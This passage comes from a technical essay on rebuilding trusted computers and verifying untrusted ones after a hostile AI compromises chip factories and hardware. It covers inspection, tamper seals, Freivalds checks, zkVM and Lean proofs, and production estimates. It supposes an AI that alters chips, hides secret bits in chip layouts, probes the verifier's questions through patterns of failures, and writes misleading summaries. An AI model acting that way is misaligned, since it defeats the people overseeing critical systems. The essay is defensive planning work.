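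The start-up program needs separate treatment because the computer reads it before any checking software is running. Rutkowska proposes moving it from the laptop's board to a small stick that the owner carries. The owner can read the stick on another machine and block changes with a physical switch. A new processor could instead include a short permanent program that checks the start-up program's hash. Inspectors would examine this permanent program along with the rest of the chip.

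### Keyboards and screens

Encryption can't contain a keyboard or a screen, because people have to type and read the unencrypted text. Precursor's keyboard consists only of switches and wires. Its owner can pull it out and hold it up to a light, as Huang explains in *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*

An ordinary colour screen has a closed controller chip whose millions of transistors include memory for the picture. Precursor's screen is black and white, with 336 by 536 dots according to Hackaday's *bunnie's Betrusted Makes First Appearance as Mobile FPGA-Based SoC Development Kit* (2020). Its circuits sit directly on the glass, and the owner can see every transistor with a bright light and a USB microscope. Huang thinks the owner probably doesn't need to look at them all, because there are too few to be used for an attack.

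A reader called whitequark had hoped to build an entire computer this way, then realized that an attacker could put transistors on the glass that look normal but are always on or always off. whitequark didn't know how to prevent this. The attack is much like the altered gates that Becker and colleagues described. The Z80, a popular processor of the 1970s, has similar transistors to confuse anyone who tried to copy it.

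This is a strong objection to a whole computer on glass, but it matters less for a screen. An always-on transistor would probably spoil part of the picture, and the owner could find the fault by displaying a few test patterns. Recording messages would take memory, which a disguised transistor doesn't provide. Another reader worried that someone might attach a tiny processor to the edge of the glass, so the owner should examine the edges as well.

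Sound is harder to check. Precursor's audio chip is closed, but the device has no built-in microphone, so it can record speech only when someone plugs in a headset. Huang expects that an implant able to record a useful amount of conversation would noticeably change the chip's size or power use. This seems plausible, since an hour of speech takes 3.6 megabytes even at a low rate of 8 kilobits a second. Rutkowska (2017) warns in *Security Through Distrusting* that microphones can also pick up keystrokes. If a computer needs a microphone or camera, she recommends a switch that physically cuts power to that part, because malicious hardware could ignore a command to turn off.

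Less obvious sensors can leak information too. A reader asked whether Precursor's motion sensor could work as a microphone. Huang thought an attacker would more likely use it to time the pauses between key presses and narrow down a password. A very cautious owner could defend against this by running the vibration motor in random bursts while typing.

### Radio chips behind a narrow link

A Wi-Fi chip handles signals from strangers and contains so much closed code that inspecting it is nearly hopeless. Precursor's designers isolated it instead, dividing the board into a trusted half, with the main processor, keyboard, screen and memory, and an untrusted half, with the Wi-Fi chip and the second FPGA.

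One serial link carries data between the halves. The main processor controls the link, and the untrusted half can send data only when the processor allows it. The processor should encrypt and number each message and add an authentication tag before sending it. Like any router on the internet, the Wi-Fi chip can then delay or lose messages but can't read them, and the receiver can detect any that it alters or replays.

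A few other wires cross the boundary. The second FPGA watches two keys so that it can wake the device. Because this would let it record some typing, the main processor disconnects those wires once it is running. The second FPGA can cut the main processor's power only when the processor permits it.

Incoming messages remain the main danger, because a bug in the software that reads them could let an attacker into the trusted half. Secrets can also leak through radio emissions and small changes in power use. Precursor reduces these leaks with a metal shield, filters, and calculations that always take the same time. Leaving out the radio would remove far more of the risk, and many jobs in a recovery don't need one.

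### Checking and sealing the board

A circuit board with only two layers of copper wiring has all of it on the outside, so an inspector can photograph both sides and compare them with a transparent print of the design. Most modern computer boards have more layers, and a wire or even a thin chip can be hidden between them. Fast memory usually needs the extra layers, but a computer as slow as the Gigatron can use a two-layer board.

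X-rays show the board's hidden copper and would usually reveal a chip hidden under another one by its metal connections. The inspector needs the design files or an old board for comparison, and these must be for the same revision, since manufacturers often change boards between batches. Precursor's designers made the optical check easier by putting all the components on one side and the sensitive ones in a single marked area.

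After inspecting a computer, its owner needs to know if anyone opens it. Crowd Supply's *Evaluating Our Hardware Security* distinguishes tamper resistance, which keeps an intruder out, from tamper evidence, which shows that one got in. Tamper resistance is largely unsolved. A laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment can probably extract a key from almost any chip that stores it permanently.

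Tamper evidence is easier. A printed sticker is a poor seal because an intruder can buy another. Glitter in nail polish settles in a random pattern that is hard to copy, but checking it reliably takes a camera and software. Precursor's owners instead write or draw on tissue paper and set it in clear epoxy over the trusted half of the board. People are good at recognising their own handwriting, so they can check this seal by eye.

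The epoxy is permanent, so nobody can repair the board afterwards. Crowd Supply expects a well-equipped attacker could still reach the keys within hours by milling away the board from behind, but this would destroy the device. That is acceptable for a defender who mainly wants to know that a computer still works as it did when they inspected it. Someone who also stores valuable secrets can keep the key in battery-backed memory, which Precursor can erase in a fraction of a second.

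### What to inspect and what to contain

A part needs inspection if it handles unencrypted information or can change what the processor does. The defender should inspect:

- the processor and all the memory on its chip
- separate memory chips, unless the processor can check their contents
- the start-up program, and the chip that holds it unless the processor checks the program's hash
- the keyboard and screen
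- the source of random numbers for keys, which can be a hundred rolls of a die
- the board and power wiring around these parts

Containment is enough for:

- drives and memory cards, with encryption, tags and a hash tree
- separate memory chips, if the processor has a circuit for checking them
- Wi-Fi chips, modems and network cards, behind a link that the processor controls
- microphones, cameras and speakers, with switches that cut their power
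- battery and charging controllers, if they have no access to the keyboard or main memory

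## Using a small trusted computer to check larger untrusted ones

A processor can safely use a malicious drive if it checks every sector the drive returns. It can use a malicious computer in a similar way, provided the answers are easier to check than to find. A fast computer may need years to find the two prime factors of a large number, but even a Gigatron could multiply the factors within seconds to confirm them. A defender with one slow, inspected computer can therefore use fast ones that an AI may control for some work.

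### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, makes up most of the work of running an AI model and much of scientific computing. Suppose an untrusted computer multiplies two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns C as the product. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test for this in 1977:

1. Fill a column r with n random zeros and ones.
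2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r. If the two final columns differ, C is wrong.

For n = 1,000, calculating the product takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications. The test multiplies a matrix by a single column three times, at about 2 million operations each, so it takes about 6 million.

A wrong answer can pass by luck. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry d that isn't zero, say in column j. When the test multiplies that row of D by r, the result is

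d·rⱼ + s

where s is the sum of the row's other terms. Whatever s is, at most one of the two choices for rⱼ can make the total zero. Each check therefore misses an error at most half the time, and 20 checks all miss it with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The 20 checks together take 120 million operations, about a seventeenth of the work of the product. If each operation took five clock ticks, Basilisk would need about 160 seconds for the product and 10 seconds for the checks.

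The untrusted computer must hand over its claimed product C before the owner chooses the random column r. If it knew r first, it could look for a wrong C that passes the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a trusted module that fixes the value of C before drawing r.

The test also needs exact arithmetic, because computers usually round decimal numbers and a correctly computed answer might therefore fail. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a version that tolerates small differences, up to a limit based on the errors in honest runs. An attacker could hide changes below that limit, so whole numbers are safer.

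An AI model writing text mostly multiplies a fixed matrix by a single column. Freivalds' test saves no time there, because multiplying the matrix by a random vector takes as long as the original multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by preparing the matrix in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads any error over many positions, so the user can find it by checking a few random ones. The preparation is itself a product of two matrices, so Freivalds' test could check it.

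With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics card got 7 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) a second from a 400-billion-parameter model on an untrusted server. The laptop itself did every step except the matrix products. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports that a user needs only 179 megabytes of local storage for a model that would otherwise take 140 gigabytes. These checks confirm that an answer came from a particular model, but they don't protect the user if that model is hostile.

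### A 350 nm chip that checks a 7 nm one

Other calculations need a more general method: the untrusted machine (the prover) supplies evidence that it followed the program, and a trusted machine (the verifier) checks that evidence. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) studies a prover chip from an advanced, untrusted factory paired with a verifier chip from an older, trusted one. It mainly compares a pair made up of a 7 nm prover and a 350 nm verifier against a single 350 nm chip that does the whole calculation.

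The method treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The verifier asks the prover random questions about the output layer, and the answers reduce any claim about that layer to a claim about the layer before it. After working back through every layer, the verifier reaches the input, which it already has and can check directly. For d layers of G operations, with numbers from a set of size F, a wrong answer passes with a probability below

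(log₂ G + 5d log₂ G) / F

if the output has G numbers. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and 61-bit numbers, this is less than one in a quadrillion. The limit holds however powerful the prover is, so an AI could not beat it by breaking a cipher.

The saving is modest, though. By the paper's cost formulas, the verifier does about 100,000 multiplications for such a calculation, compared with 164,000 to do it directly if half the operations are multiplications. The prover does roughly 64 million. This can still save energy because a multiplication takes about 220 nanojoules at 350 nm but only 0.21 at 45 nm, and less still on a 7 nm chip.

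Wahby and colleagues found that the pair beat the single old chip only when the two factories' technologies were more than a decade apart and the calculation had tens of thousands of operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in some encryption methods, the pair roughly matched the old chip at 1,024 points and did two to three times better on larger transforms. The pair also did about twice as well on a common encryption step when handling several hundred cases at once. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than the modern chip running without checks. These results come from simulations and a cost model, since the team didn't manufacture the chips.

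The verifier also needs secret data for its questions, which another trusted computer must prepare. At 10,000 calculations a second, the verifier would use up a 10-terabyte drive of this data in about a day. Preparing the data takes more work than doing the calculation directly, so the method is worthwhile only if many verifiers can share the same data. Wahby and colleagues suggest a few thousand. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), a later paper by several of the same researchers, notes that the original estimates of the method's overhead ignored this preparation. A defender with only a handful of checkable computers would probably do less work by running the calculations directly on them.

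### Proofs for ordinary programs

Newer systems can prove that a computer ran an ordinary program correctly, with no special chip or secret data. Many are zkVMs, which run a program for a simple processor, often RISC-V, and produce a short proof of the result. The table compares general systems with two built for AI models.

| System | What it proves | Prover's work compared with running the job | Proof size | Time to check |
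|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most zkVMs, 2025 | any program | about 1,000,000 times | – | – |
| Jolt, 2025 | any program | under 100,000 times | about 50 KB | – |
| Lattice Jolt, 2026 | any program | about 10,000 times | under 100 KB | – |
| FlashProve, 2026 | a 400-billion-parameter AI model | 70 to 95 times | about 19 MB | about 21 s |
| Sable, 2026 | AI models of about 30 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times | about 111 to 500 MB | 19 to 56 s |

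The first three rows come from *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* (2025) and *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* (2026), both by a16z crypto, an investment firm that develops Jolt. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) also found that two competing zkVMs were orders of magnitude slower than running a program normally. Anthropic announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and the overhead figure comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The last row comes from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

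Lattice Jolt can prove over 10 million processor cycles a second on a MacBook. Basilisk runs at 62 million cycles a second, so it could finish many programs sooner than the MacBook could prove them. A job that took Basilisk an hour would take one MacBook about six hours to prove. The defender gains only with many fast machines, such as a hundred MacBooks, which could prove the same job in about four minutes if the work divided evenly. The prover also needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, so it would have to prove a long program in pieces.

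Checking a proof takes much less computation. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *benchmarking zkvms*, a computer can check the proof for a block of transactions in a couple of milliseconds. In *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs* (2025), the computer scientist Justin Thaler sets a target of at most 16 milliseconds on a standard processor. Basilisk has about a fiftieth of the clock speed and does less per cycle, so it might take several seconds. It would need at least 15 minutes, and probably hours, to check Sable's proofs, and they are too large for its memory.

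Thaler also warns that zkVMs are full of bugs. A mistake in the prover usually stops it from producing a valid proof, but a mistake in the verifier could let an AI pass off a false result. Verifier programs are more than ten times simpler than provers, so it's more realistic for people to audit them. Most systems avoid back-and-forth questions by deriving the verifier's random choices from a hash, and researchers aren't certain this is always safe. A defender with both machines in the same room could keep the questions interactive and make the random choices by rolling dice.

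### Mathematical proofs

Finding a mathematical proof can require an enormous search, but a program can check each step of a finished proof by fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program called the kernel does the checking. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, short enough for a person to read. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) explains that faulty search software can miss a proof or submit a bad one, but a correct kernel won't accept a false theorem.

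A proof file can still be used to attack the software around the kernel. Lean can run arbitrary code while it prepares a proof for checking, and some settings skip the kernel. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) therefore accepts AI-written proofs only after a tool called Comparator has compiled them in isolation and replayed them through the kernel. Comparator also checks that each proof proves exactly the requested theorem and adds no assumptions. The kernel could also have a bug, and if that bug let it accept a proof of a contradiction, it would accept a proof of anything. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) suggests using independently written checkers to guard against this.

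Some proofs would take too long to check on a small computer. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a formal proof that used about 478,000 hours of processor time, or 55 years on a single processor. The proof ran some checks as compiled programs to save time, so readers had to trust the compiler as well as Lean's kernel. The paper shows the danger with a small example in which a mismatched library led Lean to accept a contradiction. A second version of the proof uses only the kernel.

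The most useful theorems for a defender would be about hardware and software, such as a proof that a processor follows its specification. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes AI-written proofs that connect a specification to a chip's design files. Lean's kernel checks that connection, but the later steps, down to the netlist, rely on equivalence checks in Yosys. People also have to read the theorem to make sure it states the right property, since a valid proof of the wrong one would be useless to them.

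### Running the same job on different machines

When there is no quick way to check a job's result, the owner can run the job on several computers and compare the results. The machines should differ in maker, age and software. Two of the first Pentiums would give the same wrong answer to certain divisions, while another company's processor would give a different answer. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) applied this approach to software by comparing the results of separate Python and Lean programs on 3,524 parts of a calculation. Comparing programs can expose a mistake in either one, but not a fault in a processor that runs both.

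When two machines disagree, the trusted computer can find out which is at fault without repeating the whole job. Each machine records a hash of its memory at every step, or recreates it on request. The trusted computer requests the hash from halfway through the job from both machines. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The trusted computer keeps halving the range this way, so a job of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. It then runs the one disputed step itself, using a hash tree to check the data that the step reads.

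Solberg calls this refereed delegation and notes that it needs an honest machine and a calculation that always gives the same result. AI models often give varying results because rounding depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers. For suitable jobs, the method takes little more computation than running the program twice and hashing its memory, which is far less than a general proof needs. A mixed set of old computers seems the best choice, though the slowest one limits the speed.

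More machines help only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. Suppose there is a probability c that something they share lets an attacker control all of them, and otherwise each of the k machines is compromised independently with probability q. The chance that all of them are compromised is

c + (1 − c)qᵏ

If q is 10% and the machines share nothing, three machines reduce the risk to 0.1%. If c is 5%, the risk stays above 5% however many machines the owner adds. Wahby and colleagues similarly note that using chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. Modern processors from competing companies may be made in the same factory and designed with the same software, so a hostile AI could have altered both. It could also have prepared them to give the same wrong answer without communicating.

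### What a correct answer doesn't prevent

An untrusted computer normally needs data in readable form to work on it, and it could leak that data by radio while returning correct answers. A method from Merbaum and colleagues can hide the data by adding a random mask to each column before sending it, then removing the mask's effect from the result. This takes a round trip for every multiplication, so it is practical only over a very fast connection. The owner could instead keep the untrusted machine in a shielded room with no network.

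An untrusted computer can hide a message in its answer if the job has many correct answers. A machine that can choose among 1,024 equally valid chip layouts can hide ten bits of a secret in its choice, and anyone who later sees the layout could read them. Wahby and colleagues point out that a prover could also reveal the verifier's earlier questions through a deliberate pattern of failures, so the verifier should never reuse those questions after a failure.

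The untrusted machine can also stop working, perhaps after months of running correctly. Checking its output cannot prevent this, so a hospital or power station needs a slower trusted computer that can take over the essential jobs.

Many tasks have no quick check. A person can easily measure the length of a proposed delivery route, but showing that no shorter route exists may take as long as finding the route did. Testing a program on a few inputs can easily miss a backdoor. A summary of a thousand documents is hard to check without reading them, and if an AI model writes a misleading summary, running the same model on three clean machines would only reproduce it.

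## How much computing each route restores, and how soon

Once hospitals, banks and power stations can't rely on fast computers, they need slower ones that can do the essential jobs. The number they can get depends mostly on how long they can wait. In the first days after a compromise, defenders can use only hardware that is already in stock. Chips from a shuttle run take months, and a new factory takes years.

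The table compares the main routes. Speeds are in VAX MIPS, a scale on which a VAX-11/780 scores 1. Figures marked ≈ are estimates, and the rest are measurements or published prices, quantities and times.

| Route | Speed of one machine | First working unit | Output per month | Inspecting one unit | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored PC (Pentium 4) | 4,012 | ≈ days | none, stock only | ≈ minutes, to read the start-up chip | its age and history, its design errors |
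| FPGA board from stock | ≈ 60 | ≈ days | ≈ 10,000 until stock runs out | ≈ minutes, bitstream only | fixed circuits, unpublished layout |
| Discrete logic (Gigatron) | ≈ 0.2 | 6 weeks | ≈ 2,000 | ≈ a day | memory chip |
| Shuttle run, 130 nm (Basilisk) | ≈ 110 | 6 to 11 months | 20 to 40 per order | ≈ 3 minutes by infrared, ≈ 560 hours by SEM | upper wiring, RTL that few people have read |
| Whole wafers from an old line (Basilisk) | ≈ 110 | ≈ 5 months | ≈ 700,000 from 1,000 wafers | as above | as above |
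| Baochip-1x, 22 nm | ≈ 400 | ≈ days from stock, months for a new batch | a few thousand from two wafers | ≈ minutes by infrared | closed bus and layout |
| New old-node factory (Basilisk) | ≈ 110 | ≈ 2 to 4 years | ≈ 700,000 from 1,000 wafers | as above | as above |

Two of the monthly outputs depend on labour. The FPGA figure assumes 50 technicians each checking and loading ten boards a day, and the Gigatron figure assumes 100 people each building one machine a day. Accredited foundries have no separate row because accreditation doesn't change a chip's speed or how long it takes to make.

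Price also limits how many machines a defender can buy. At the prices in Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0*, a million dollars would buy roughly 1,700 Precursors or 110,000 Baochip-1x circuit boards. The Baochip-1x board is probably faster too, but it lacks the protection against factory tampering that the Precursor's FPGA provides.

### Why clock speed misleads

The VAX-11/780 is about five times as fast as the Gigatron despite its slower clock (5 MHz against 6.3 MHz), because each VAX instruction does far more. The Gigatron's score is an estimate based on how quickly it could compute hashes compared with a 6502.

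Basilisk has no published Dhrystone score, but its CVA6 core has a CoreMark score. *Using a Performance Model to Implement a Superscalar CVA6* (2024) gives 3.10 CoreMark per megahertz, or about 192 at 62 MHz. A 133 MHz Pentium scores 283 on CoreMark and about 162 VAX MIPS, so Basilisk's 192 is equivalent to about 110 VAX MIPS. The paper also describes a version of the core that can start two instructions per clock tick and scores 4.35 CoreMark per megahertz. This version would raise Basilisk to about 150 VAX MIPS at the same clock speed.

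These tests are small enough to run mostly from a processor's cache. Basilisk's connection to its main memory carries at most 124 megabytes a second, so programs that use a lot of data will run more slowly than the score suggests. In a 2023 talk, Somlo said that logging in to the FPGA computer that runs Fedora took 20 to 30 minutes, because the computer first had to load the necessary programs into memory. Relabelling the files on its memory card took about a day. Simpler software would help a defender more than a slightly faster clock would.

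### Making chips faster than anyone can inspect them

Basilisk is a useful test case because it is a large chip. A thesis from November 2026, *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026), still calls it the largest design with open source at every stage. For a wafer of diameter d and chips of area A, the number of whole chips is roughly

N = πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

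The subtraction allows for chips that the wafer's round edge cuts off. With d = 200 mm and A = 34.4 mm², N is 913 − 76, or about 840. A thousand wafers would yield about 840,000 chips before defects. With one fatal defect for every 2 cm² of silicon, about 700,000 of them would work.

Together, these 700,000 computers would provide only about as much computing power as 19,000 Pentium 4s. Their advantage is that each could be used in a different place.

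One electron microscope would need about 560 hours to image each chip at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved at 90 nm. Keeping up with 840,000 chips a month would take around 640,000 microscopes running day and night, and the imaging would destroy every chip.

Sampling can make the job manageable, depending on which attack the defender fears. If one chip in 100 has been tampered with, finding an altered chip takes about 300 checks, which would occupy ten microscopes for almost two years. Changes to the masks are much easier to find. If the masks hold 12 copies of Basilisk, an inspector can take one chip from each position, and ten microscopes could image all 12 in four weeks.

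Infrared inspection could cover every chip. At five seconds per square millimetre, a scan takes about three minutes. If handling adds another two minutes, about 100 scanners could keep up with the month's output. Each scan produces about 780 million pixels at the resolution of Huang's machine. If comparing a pixel with the layout takes 100 clock cycles, one Basilisk needs 21 minutes per chip, and 400 of them could process all the images. The first batch of trusted chips could therefore help inspect the next, but someone would first have to finish the software that recognises gates.

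Electron microscopes are thus a bottleneck, but infrared scanners probably aren't. With infrared inspection, the harder problem may be turning bare silicon into computers, since every Basilisk needs memory chips, a power supply and a circuit board. These later steps can be slow. In bunnie studios' announcement, Huang expected a few thousand Baochip-1x chips from two wafers and no more until late 2026, partly because it takes time to get from blank silicon to assembled devices. *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (bunnie, 2026) reports that the finished boards left the factory on 26 June. Huang, who writes as bunnie, could not promise delivery dates because customs clearance was slow.

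### What is available when

Stored PCs and FPGA boards can be working within days if somebody has kept them with clean software and printed instructions. If not, the defender has to find the boards first. The board Somlo used was sold out at the time of the talk. Discrete logic is also quick for anyone who has a kit, but building from loose parts takes weeks.

Shuttle schedules can slip. In *GF180MCU Run 1*, wafer.space planned to ship chips about 15 weeks after the design deadline, but *GF180MCU Run 2 is Here!* (Ansell, 2026) reports that only some had shipped after about 22 weeks. The factory's work took about as long as planned, so most of the delay probably arose before or after it.

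A defender can shorten this delay by keeping a set of inspected masks in a locked cupboard. The wait then falls to roughly the 12 weeks of processing, plus packaging and inspection. This seems to be one of the cheapest preparations, because a mask set for an old node costs far less than a factory and doesn't need updating. The masks would have to fit a particular foundry's machines, so a careful defender would prepare sets for two foundries.

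A new factory is the slowest route. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives construction company Exyte's estimates of how long it takes to build one: 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and builders don't work around the clock. Both estimates are for an industry that has working computers and suppliers. Emergency powers could shorten the wait for permits, but not the time needed to tune the manufacturing process after construction.

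### Can an FPGA computer design the first chip?

Each route can supply the tools for the next. The most useful case would be an FPGA computer that runs the design software for a new chip, so that no suspect machine handles the layout. Basilisk's published tool run times allow a rough test of this idea.

Sauter and colleagues needed about 26 hours to synthesise and lay out Basilisk on a 2.5 GHz Xeon. Somlo's FPGA computer was 300 to 540 times slower than a laptop. If it were slower than the Xeon by the same factor, it would need 11 to 19 months for the same work. It could take longer if the Xeon used several cores at once.

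Memory is a worse obstacle. Synthesis used about 14 times as much memory as the FPGA computer has, so the job is not feasible on this machine.

A small microcontroller is much more realistic. On the same Xeon, MLEM took 6.6 minutes for synthesis and 0.9 hours for placement and routing, which would take 13 to 23 days on the FPGA computer. If memory use grows in proportion to the amount of logic, MLEM's synthesis would need about 660 megabytes, slightly too much for a board with 512 megabytes, but a chip half its size should fit. An FPGA computer could lay out a simple chip in less time than a foundry takes to make it.

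Somlo's larger FPGA board has eight cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, which might be just enough memory for Basilisk's synthesis. Its cores run two to three times as fast, but placement and routing would still take several months unless the software could spread the work over all eight. Building the machine also requires Xilinx's closed tools, so a defender would want to make and store its bitstream beforehand.

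Better software could change these results considerably. *Insights from Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2024) reported that synthesis took 75 gigabytes of memory, ten times the later figure. Part of the saving came from a new program that reads the chip's source code directly instead of converting it to an older, bulkier form. The two papers give different figures for the original tools' memory use (217 gigabytes in one and 35 in the other), so the true improvement may be smaller than tenfold. Even so, the saving is a reason to include recent versions as well as old ones when storing design tools for an emergency.

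For a chip as large as Basilisk, it is better to produce the layout on a fast offline PC, which takes a day, and use the trusted computer only to check it. An equivalence check can run one block at a time, which needs less memory. Nobody seems to have published how long checking Basilisk would take on a slow processor, so a defender should find out before an emergency.

### What basic services need

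Signing a key or a message takes very little computing. Huang uses Precursor every day for passwords and login keys, according to *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Even a Gigatron could prepare a one-use key and sign with it in about 24 seconds, or about 3,600 times a day.

Industrial control also needs little computing power. The controllers that run pumps and valves typically repeat their program every 10 to 100 milliseconds, and a Gigatron executes about 63,000 simple instructions in 10 milliseconds. It is harder to connect a new computer to each plant's sensors and rewrite the plant's control program. Replacement chips for old equipment might help. Wafer.space says its first run included an open processor that fits a Z80 socket. That processor could replace the Z80 in an old controller without a new circuit board.

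Payment systems publish how many payments they handle. The table shows how many machines as fast as Basilisk they would need if each payment took a full second of computing.

| US payment system | Payments or transfers | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| FedNow (instant payments) | 23,050 a day | ≈ 1 |
| Fedwire Securities | 127,830 a day | ≈ 2 |
| ACH (wages, bills and transfers) | 35.2 billion a year | ≈ 1,600 |

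The daily figures are 2025 averages from the Federal Reserve's *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) and *Fedwire® Securities Service* (2026). The annual total comes from Nacha's *Same Day ACH and Business-to-Business Payments Propel ACH Network Volume Growth* (2026), and the last row assumes 250 working days a year.

One second is a generous allowance. Checking a hash-based signature takes about 500 hashes, which Basilisk would finish in 24 milliseconds at 3,000 clock ticks per hash. That leaves most of the second for updating accounts and checking the drive. FedNow is still new and small, so the ACH figure is a better guide to what a country needs. Keeping accounts consistent across 1,600 machines would be difficult, but ACH payments travel in batches, so banks could divide them up. Banks would also need their own computers.

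Telephone exchanges ran on slow computers for decades. The *Bell System Technical Journal* (1969) says that a 10,000-line exchange outside a big city usually had to handle 16,000 calls in its busiest hour, or between four and five a second. *1A Processor* (1977) describes a later Bell processor for large exchanges that took 700 nanoseconds per basic instruction, or about 1.4 million instructions a second. Basilisk probably executes around 30 million a second, so it could easily set up and end the calls for 10,000 lines.

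Carrying the voices is harder. The 1969 requirement also included 40,000 "hundred-call-seconds" in the hour, or about 1,100 conversations at once. If each caller's voice takes the usual 64 kilobits a second, the exchange receives about 142 megabits a second, more than twice what Basilisk's fastest link to another chip can carry. The old exchanges avoided this problem because their computers only controlled the separate switches that carried the voices. A defender could do the same, with an FPGA as the switch.

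Modern exchanges are also much busier. *MERLIN LEGEND Communications System Release 6.0 System Manager's Guide* (1998) describes a 1983 exchange that served 100,000 lines and 650,000 calls an hour, about four times as many calls per line as in the 1969 requirement. Mobile networks need far more computing still, because they must process radio signals and keep track of every phone. So a slow replacement would probably have to start with landlines.

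A service that people depend on also needs spare machines. Bell's engineers duplicated the whole processor, with one copy running and the other ready to take over. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* gives the average time until both are broken at once as approximately

μ / (2λ²)

Here λ is how often one processor fails and μ is how quickly staff can repair it. If each processor fails once in 30 days and a repair takes a day, both will be down together about once in 450 days. Two unreliable home-built computers can therefore make a fairly reliable pair, as long as the same fault doesn't affect both.

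### The gap to modern data centres

None of these routes would restore modern AI. Basilisk can perform at most two floating-point operations per clock tick, or 124 million a second. A month's output from the factory, 840,000 chips from 1,000 wafers, would reach about 104 trillion a second if the chips divided the work perfectly. That would match one or two of Nvidia's H100s, AI chips from 2022 that can each do 67 trillion at the same precision.

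At Basilisk's best efficiency of 18.9 million operations per second per watt, the 840,000 chips would use at least 5.5 megawatts, while H100s with equivalent computing power would use about one kilowatt. AI chips are even faster with the less precise numbers that AI models use, reaching nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The 840,000 Basilisks would need almost a century to do that, and today's models take far more computing to train. Search engines, video services and detailed weather forecasts would also have to wait for modern chips, or run on untrusted ones whose answers people can check.

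### If the factories still work but nobody trusts them

In this case defenders can combine the routes in the following order:

1. In the first days, they start stored PCs and use simple discrete computers to check the hashes of stored files.
2. In the first weeks, they load those files onto FPGA boards and give them the most urgent jobs, such as keys, payments and control of essential equipment.
3. At the same time, they send an old foundry a chip design from offline storage, or supply masks that they have already inspected. The foundry disconnects its machines from outside networks.
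4. After three to six months, the first wafers arrive. Inspectors open a sample and scan the rest with infrared light.
5. The new chips take over from the FPGA boards and help to inspect later batches.

If the line delivers 1,000 wafers a month from the sixth month on, defenders will have about 5 million working chips by the end of the first year. That is thousands of times what the ACH estimate requires, so computing power would no longer be the main limit on simple services. Software, memory chips and people who can install the machines would be scarcer.

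The estimate holds only if the AI doesn't ruin wafers, and each failed batch would add about three months. Defenders should therefore start at two or more foundries at once, even if one could supply enough chips. They might also order more Baochip-1x chips, since the production masks already exist and one Baochip-1x machine does the work of nearly four Basilisks. Parts of the chip are closed, so it suits jobs where a hidden fault would do limited harm.

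### If no factory can run

Without semiconductor factories, every route depends on existing stock. This includes discrete logic, because gate chips and separate transistors also come from those factories. A government would have to decide how to divide the machines it has among competing jobs.

The FPGA stock might still cover some basic services. An FPGA computer is about half as fast as Basilisk, so the ACH workload would take around 3,000 boards, or 6,000 with a spare for each. A country with 50 million telephone lines, divided into exchanges of 10,000 lines, would need another 10,000 boards to control the calls, or two per exchange. These 16,000 boards are a small fraction of the millions of FPGAs that people could perhaps recover from existing equipment. Hospitals, shops and transport companies need computers too, but it is much harder to estimate how many.

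Repairing a damaged old line would offer the best chance of making new chips, but it would probably take longer than the one to three months that factories have needed to recover from ordinary fires and power cuts. CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* explains that a factory depends on water, electricity, trained staff and nearby suppliers. Many of its chemicals and gases have a limited shelf life, so a stockpile needs regular replacement. If suppliers had also stopped, the lack of a single gas might keep the repaired line from running.

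Taking over a factory already under construction could save time, but few suit this purpose. Of 18 projects the industry expected to start in 2025, only three were for 200 mm wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. A new line would probably take longer than the normal 19 to 38 months to build, because the companies that make its equipment would have lost their computers too. Meanwhile the old computers would wear out, so a country that expected to wait four years should keep a good share of its working ones switched off as spares.
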